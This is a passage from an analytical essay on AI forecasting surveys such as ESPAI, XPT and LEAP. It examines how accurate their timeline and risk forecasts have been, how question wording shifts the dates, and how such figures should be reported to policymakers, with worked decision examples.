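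The remaining questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts for the three ratings that could be checked were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are a very small sample.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, since this group was about right on benchmarks, one might "naively" conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030. The conclusion is naive because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it sooner. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much they matter, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades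 away.

### Time horizons in 2026

In its spring 2026 round, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

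The experts' forecast amounts to one doubling every seven months:

8.4 months / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 7.1 months

At the faster four-month rate, the same starting point would have given 6.4 hours by December. The experts had in effect extended the average trend between 2019 and early 2025, although METR had already published evidence of a faster one.

The final result will probably be well above the experts' forecast. Under the assumptions used earlier, METR's November chart suggests an 80% horizon of about eight hours, a level the median expert had expected in 2030.

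### The Riemann hypothesis

The other test concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by three dates. The medians were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

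On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after that survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), he said he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step.

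Volunteers verified the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran another full check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found no errors.

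The LEAP question is still open because its rules require more than a proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute must recognise the solution, which it will do only if mathematicians generally accept the result at least two years after publication. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* therefore lists the Riemann hypothesis as "solved" mathematically but "active" at the Clay Institute.

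Because of this rule, a forecaster can foresee the proof and still score badly. Even if the two years began on the day of release, they would end in November 2028, too late for the 2027 date. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed the rule and answered 2% for 2027, which will earn a nearly perfect score. Someone who foresaw the proof but missed the rule, and answered 95%, will get one of the worst scores. The 2030 question could still resolve either way. The institute has awarded the prize for only one problem, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and the award came in 2010.

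The answer for 2040 is very likely to be yes. If it is, an expert who said 30% will have a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for the median expert and 0.04 for someone who said 81%. One event can't show that 30% was unreasonable, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The forecasters' written reasons are more informative. Some who gave low forecasts were right to rely on the Clay rules. Others wrote that such problems need "truly out of the box thinking" beyond current AI, an argument that has held up poorly.

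The 2023 ESPAI allows a cleaner comparison because its question was about feasibility and had no waiting rule. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do a task that Grace and colleagues label "Millennium Prize" within 27 years. A model did it after three years, although it worked with a mathematician.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. An early median from just 17 forecasters was December 2035. This proof may never count, because Alpöge took part in the work. The same event could confirm one forecast, come too late for another and not count for a third.

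### Is change sturdier than level?

Even if nobody knows which wording gives the right date, the same wording used twice might show whether opinion has moved. Suppose a particular form of question multiplies every waiting time by some constant c. If the true waits in two surveys are W₁ and W₂, the ratio of the published ones is:

(c × W₂) / (c × W₁) = W₂ / W₁

If the distortion multiplies both forecasts by the same factor c, it cancels from the percentage change between them but makes the difference in years c times too large. The percentage change should therefore be more reliable than the change in years.

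ESPAI's two events behaved this way between 2022 and 2023. The shifts of 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL look very different, but measured from the year of each survey, the waits changed as follows:

| Event | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | −37% |
| FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | −35% |

Both expected waits shrank by just over a third. Someone who distrusts both dates can still conclude that AI researchers' expectations changed a lot in one year.

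The agreement does not hold for the earlier period. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast wait for HLMI fell by 16% while the forecast wait for FAOL rose by 16%, and a constant distortion could not produce opposite changes.

Forecasts for individual tasks have not all moved in the same direction as the headline HLMI forecast. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. When Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later, even though the HLMI forecast had moved earlier.

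Part of that result comes from how the question is asked, because a survey that asks how many years remain can't produce a date in the past. If researchers said in 2016 that AI would win the World Series of Poker by 2019, and it did, the earliest date anyone could give in 2023 was 2023. In Levermore's list, 11 of the 32 tasks had median dates that had already passed by 2023. This effect could therefore explain at most about 11 of the 15 later dates, so at least a few reflect real changes of mind or tasks that proved harder than expected.

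Other beliefs hardly moved, while the forecast date of HLMI shifted by more than a decade. In all three rounds of ESPAI, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. These are round numbers, though, so opinion may still have shifted without changing the medians.

#### Asking the same people twice

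ESPAI surveyed different people each time, but LEAP asked the same panel twice about AI's impact by 2040. The average forecast rose slightly, by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and only 0.07 among the public. The question's wording also stayed the same, so a new definition didn't cause the increases.

Even with the wording and the respondents fixed, the headline figure depends on several choices, including how the answers are summarized. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to one expert in five moving their whole forecast up by one level, which sounds modest. But from the same answers, the Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%, which sounds like a marked change.

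Another choice is whom to leave out. The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters from a panel that began with about 400. If the missing members did not change their minds at all, the experts' average rise would be closer to 0.13.

People also answer inconsistently. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of them had presumably changed their minds, and some would have given a different number if asked a week later. Asking a random part of the panel the same question again after a few days would show how much of the movement is noise.

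The same wording can also change meaning over time. Someone who read "AI" in summer 2025 may have pictured a chatbot, but by spring 2026 they may have pictured a system that works alone for hours. The distortion c is then no longer constant, so it doesn't cancel.

Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates robust, because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and computed models, while the exact dates depend heavily on definitions and methods. The ESPAI results from 2022 to 2023 support this view. But the methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts. A long series of revisions in one direction is also slightly worrying, because a forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be earlier should move the current one now. The XPT and LEAP results suggest that many forecasters have revised their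 estimates too slowly.

### What accuracy reveals about extinction

XPT participants who were more accurate on short-run questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

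There is still a case for trusting the experts more on AI, because its progress surprised them less. They gave the four results in the XPT table between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the four results count as a single surprise, the typical ratio favours them by about 2.8 to 1.

An equal-weight average of the AI experts' 3% risk of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.7%. Giving the experts more weight for their track record raises this to 2.3% at 2.8 to 1 and 3.0% at 65 to 1, so even the most generous weighting doesn't double the estimate. This reweighting also assumes that people who are better at predicting how fast benchmark scores rise are better at predicting whether AI will kill everyone, and the near-zero correlations don't support this assumption.

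On the resolved questions, individual XPT forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. Applied to human extinction, that rule gives a probability of zero every year. It will be correct every year until extinction happens, so its perfect record until then would not show that the risk is zero.

Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another sees almost none. If humanity survives the decade, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second nearly 100%. An observer who started with 50% on each being right would then put about 47% on the first.

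Timelines are easier to test than catastrophe probabilities. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

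## How should these figures be reported to policymakers?

Politicians and journalists tend to quote a single figure about the future of AI without the question it answers. Official reviews mostly avoid such figures and describe expert opinion in words like "implausible" and "likely". A minister needs the figure together with the question, who answered it, and some idea of whether a different question would have changed the decision.

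### How the numbers travel

Six of the seven papers in Adamczewski's count gave only the earlier ESPAI date, for HLMI, and none gave only the later one, for FAOL. Grace and colleagues had given both dates equal prominence. Seven papers is a small sample, but if a coin toss had decided which date each of those six gave, all six would have given the same one only about 3% of the time. Their writers may have chosen HLMI because it sounds more like "human-level AI", rather than because they wanted an alarming figure. PYMNTS, a trade publication, also used the HLMI date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, although the article mentions that the survey also covered full automation.

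Writers have several catastrophe figures to choose from, and they report different ones. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance (37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% within 100 years and calls it extinction risk, although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half the respondents gave 5% or more. All these numbers are accurate, but a reader who saw only one might remember "half the field", "one in seven" or "one in twenty". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* sets a better example by giving the question, the median of 5%, the mean of 16.2% and the number of answers together.

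Figures change further when politicians quote them in parliament. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, quoted in lovkush's blog post *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, Lord Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligent AI could cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. If he meant the 2022 ESPAI, none of its three questions about such outcomes mentioned superintelligence, and his claim fits only the one about losing control of AI, where the median answer from roughly 150 people was 10%. On the other two questions, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the median for extinction in general was 5%.

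The dates in that debate were also hard to compare. Lord Clement-Jones said many experts expect superintelligence within five to ten years. Lord Tarassenko thought the next generation of leading models would probably reach "general AGI", and Lord Patel called the timelines long.

A few days later Baroness Berger asked the government when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied that "some experts" believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His answer was true, but he could have given a number. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 15% of the researchers who named years for HLMI gave 2030 or earlier as the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. For FAOL, the same share gave 2043 or earlier.

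In Washington, the exact figure may matter less. Axios reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear warnings like Hubinger's as a safety alarm rather than a probability, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for colleagues. As an alarm, 5% would probably have worked as well as 10%, but in a cost-benefit calculation the lower figure would halve the expected harm.

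### What the official reviews do

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries, gave no percentage for loss of control. It reported that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also reports disagreement. Its chapter on future capabilities describes four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. It calls all four plausible but doesn't assign them probabilities.

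Bengio and colleagues do give numbers for narrower questions. One is the chance that AI progress will speed up enough for six years of advances, such as those from 2018 to 2024, to happen in two. They report both the median from AI forecasting experts, 20%, and the median from superforecasters, 8%.

Although the review gave no date for AGI, its projection for software tasks still depended on a choice of trend. It used METR's older trend, with a doubling every seven months, and projected that AI would complete hours-long projects with 80% success in 2027 or 2028. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, three months after the review was published. A second projection using the four-month doubling time would have prepared readers for that result.

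Official documents also draw on one another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 review's description of expert opinion word for word. The House of Lords Library relied heavily on the same review for a January 2026 briefing, which gives no date or percentage and notes disagreement about "when, if ever" loss of control will become a significant risk. A minister who reads all three could easily mistake them for independent assessments.

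*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes the same problem among individuals. Its author suspects that most people's timelines come from the same ten or so forecasters, and asks people to state whose view they are repeating and how they arrived at it. A government briefing could include this information in a footnote.

Reporting both dates can still mislead policymakers if the definitions are wrong. Sarma and colleagues report 2047 and 2116, but say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents to the survey question behind that date were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A minister who trusted the paper's description might conclude that society will have 69 years to adapt after the technology exists, which the survey does not support.

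### Should governments use the numbers at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters of extinction have no special evidence, so their guesses deserve no more trust than other people's. Shendruk points out that estimates of a passenger's risk of dying in a plane crash draw on a century of flights, while human extinction has no such record. In this view, averaging many guesses doesn't make the result reliable.

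Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on the size of its harms and benefits. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace also thinks the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But Grace recommends that governments treat the numbers as rough estimates that call for urgent, more careful analysis, rather than act on the exact figures.

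The two positions are closer than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't affect the finding that many AI researchers are worried, because that finding only measures opinion. Grace's reply shows that somebody has to guess, but not that 5% is a better guess than 0.5%. The objection is also weaker for timelines, because researchers can at least score the same people's forecasts of nearer events.

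Adamczewski wants a single pooled estimate because readers will pick one date anyway. The shortest suggested wording is that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

Even with pooling, readers can pick the date that suits them, as someone who wants an early date can quote 2048 and a sceptic can quote 2103. Another weakness of the shortest wording is that the curve gives a 40% chance of a date outside the range. That includes a 20% chance of automation before 2048, which may be what a government most needs to plan for. Still, Adamczewski is right that two separate dates can confuse people, as Sarma and colleagues' mistake shows.

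Sarma and colleagues favour ranges and scenarios. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Governments should prepare for several possible futures and invest first in what is useful in all of them, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems.

Policymakers can use a wide range to justify any policy, though. The four scenarios for 2030 exclude very little, and a minister can pick a favourite scenario as easily as a favourite date. Without probabilities, a future with a 1% chance looks as important as one with a 50% chance. Sarma and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that the usual argument for early preparation, that being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too soon, can justify almost any precautionary spending if taken to extremes.

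A range with reasons is still the best of these options, because it is the only one from which a minister can learn why the number changes. Whether it helps depends on how people read it and whether anyone compares it with an actual decision.

### How people read ranges

Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a figure, on a topic such as migration or unemployment, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in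 words. The ranges were fairly narrow and described measured facts, so a range of several decades around a forecast might reduce trust more.

Probability words also lose information when they appear without numbers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries how they interpreted the UN climate panel's probability phrases, such as "very likely", which officially means at least 90%. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as less extreme than the panel intended, but came closer to the official meanings when the numbers appeared next to the words. The AI safety reviews use "likely" and "implausible" for loss of control without a numerical scale.

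Readers also have to guess how likely the different values in a range are. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that these guesses vary a lot. Some people think every value is equally likely, and others think values near the middle are more likely than those at the ends. Including a best estimate leads more readers to favor the middle, and a simple graph reduces the differences between readers.

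The 50% dates across the ESPAI analyses range from 2040 to 2116, but the two ends come from different questions, and neither question produced the midpoint, 2078. Reports should therefore label each end with its question.

In a later study, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's worldviews influenced how they read an ambiguous range. This supports Adamczewski's suspicion that readers find the answer they prefer. But the effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which supports explaining the range instead of replacing it with one number.

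### A short report for a minister

A report on the 2023 ESPAI could look like this:

> In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the typical AI researcher gave machines between a 10% and a 90% chance of being able to do all human work by 2073, depending on the question. No version of the question produced even odds before 2040. The survey received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the researchers invited. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines could do every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption.

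| Median answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, researchers naming years | 2028 | 2043 |
| Every task, researchers giving probabilities | 2033 | 2063 |
| Every occupation, researchers naming years | 2063 | 2093 |
| Every occupation, researchers giving probabilities | 2073 | after 2073 |

Among researchers who named years, the 50% date was 50 years later for occupations than for tasks. For tasks, asking for probabilities instead of years made the date 20 years later, and using a different averaging method moved it by three to six years. Researchers also disagreed with each other, and the middle 70% of those who named years for tasks gave 50% dates between 2030 and 2073. On four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, the medians were 5% or 10%.

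The opening sentences give the range and the findings that held whichever choices were made, because people are most likely to quote those sentences. "At least 10% by 2073" would have been accurate but misleading on its own, because it reflects only the most sceptical version. The researchers who named years for tasks gave a 90% chance by the same date.

The table uses the medians of what people typed, so anyone with the data can check them without fitting curves, but it omits the published dates. A minister who has seen 2047 in the news will need a note explaining that this date combines both kinds of answer about tasks, and that the same method gives 2116 for occupations. A second note should explain that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The minister should also know that the answers are three years old and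 that AI has advanced quickly since then.

### Would the decision change?

Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. A simple test can show which kind a policy is:

1. Work out the date or probability at which the best choice would change.
2. Compare it with the result of each specification.
3. If all the results are on one side, the choice of specification doesn't matter for this decision. If they are on both sides, find out which choices divide them.

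Suppose a government is considering an institute to test AI systems (the amounts are invented). It would cost £1 billion over twenty years. If machines became able to do all human work by 2043, the institute would prevent £200 billion of damage, and otherwise it would be useless. The institute is worth its cost if the probability p of this happening satisfies:

p × £200 billion > £1 billion, so p > 0.5%

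The ESPAI answers for 2043 are:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, median | 30% | 2% |
| Probabilities, average | 35% | 12% |
| Named years, median | 50% | about 5% |

The last figure is based on the assumption of a straight line from zero today to the median researcher's 10% after 40 years. All six figures are above 0.5%, so the minister should build the institute whichever is right. The lowest, 2%, would still justify building it as long as the institute prevented more than £50 billion of damage.

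Some researchers might still disagree, since at least 15% of those who gave probabilities for occupations put the chance by 2043 at zero. The £200 billion figure also depends on a second forecast, of how much the institute would help. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a government judge whether a policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the risk differs with and without a given policy. ESPAI included no such questions, so its results can show that the date doesn't matter here but not that the institute would work.

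#### A decision that does change

Suppose the government plans to lend money to students in 2028 and will break even only if they repay it from their wages until 2053. It will make the loans unless machines are more likely than not to be able to do all human work by then. Its decision therefore depends on whether the 50% date is earlier than 2053.

| Specification | 50% date | Make the loans? |
|---|---|---|
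| Tasks, named years, averaged curves | 2040 | no |
| Tasks, named years, median | 2043 | no |
| Tasks, both forms, averaged curves | 2047 | no |
| Tasks, probabilities, averaged curves | 2057 | yes |
| Tasks, probabilities, median | 2063 | yes |
| Occupations, probabilities, median | after 2073 | yes |
| Occupations, named years, median | 2093 | yes |
| Occupations, both forms, averaged curves | 2116 | yes |

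Three of the eight specifications count against the loans. Reading this as a 3 in 8 chance that the loans will fail would repeat the "illusion of probability", because the share depends on which specifications are included. Removing the 2047 row, which only combines the answers behind 2040 and 2057, lowers the share from 38% to 29% even though the researchers' answers are the same.

A probability would have to come from the forecasts themselves, weighted by how much the minister trusts each question. On the published curves, with straight lines between the known points, the chance by 2053 is about 53% for tasks and 21% for occupations. If w is the weight on the question about tasks, the combined chance is:

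w × 53% + (1 − w) × 21%

This exceeds 50% only if w is above about 0.9. A minister who uses these curves should therefore make the loans unless almost certain that the question about tasks is the right one. The row count did not show this, because it records only whether a date is before or after 2053, not the probability each forecast gives the event.

The test also shows that a study of how fast employers adopt AI might be more useful to this minister than another survey of dates, because students can keep earning for some time after machines become able to do their jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI as accurate as a doctor in research settings often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Adding five years to every date still leaves three of the eight before 2053, but with a delay of more than 13 years, all eight would favour the loans.

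Newer forecasts would not settle the matter either. LEAP's forecast of 2050 is before the deadline, but its unconditional equivalent, about 2057, is after it. The AI Futures Project's much earlier forecasts would count against the loans.

#### Which risk is too high?

The same test applies to catastrophe probabilities. Lord Strasburger argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. If a government made 1% its threshold for action, its decision would depend on whose estimate it used. The ESPAI medians of 5% to 10% and the XPT AI experts' 3% are above that threshold, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it.

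At a threshold of 0.1%, the estimates from all these groups would support action, except the public's answer in the odds format, 1 in 30 million. The minister would have to decide whether to trust answers given in that format. The threshold should depend on how much the policy would sacrifice. A measure that sacrifices little could be worthwhile at 0.01%, while a ban that gave up large medical benefits might need a probability much higher than 1%.

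### Preparing the next survey

Most of this is easier if researchers and officials agree on it beforehand. Besides registering the list of specifications, survey researchers could publish a draft summary with the numbers left blank, so that nobody can choose the more striking event after seeing the answers. Officials could also write down their thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise a minister who has seen the superforecasters' 0.38% can set the threshold at 1% or 0.1% to suit a decision already made.

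Fixed thresholds have limits. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against making any response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. They also warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may not have time to watch the indicators and then act.

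Open data and code would let a minister's own analysts run the decision test. Adamczewski published the code with the survey data and automated checks, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future rounds. However, the method behind Adamczewski's "flexible" curves is proprietary and runs on a paid service, although others can reproduce the analysis from the saved results. Since those curves hardly changed the ESPAI dates, a public body could use a standard curve instead.

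AI Impacts has kept its core questions almost identical since 2016, including in a further round in 2024. This consistency helps readers tell a change of opinion from a change of wording, but it also preserves any flaws in the wording, such as whatever leads people to give such different dates for the automation of tasks and of occupations. The survey could ask half of its respondents the old questions and the other half clearer ones. With as many replies as in 2023, each half would have nearly 1,400 people, almost twice as many as the whole 2022 survey.

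Sceptics should help to write the new questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. As Scientific American reported, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He is also a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues' review, so a lack of interest in AI safety can't explain his refusal. AI Impacts replies to this kind of criticism that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That is a fair answer about the order of the questions, but more sceptics might also respond to a survey that a sceptic had helped to write.
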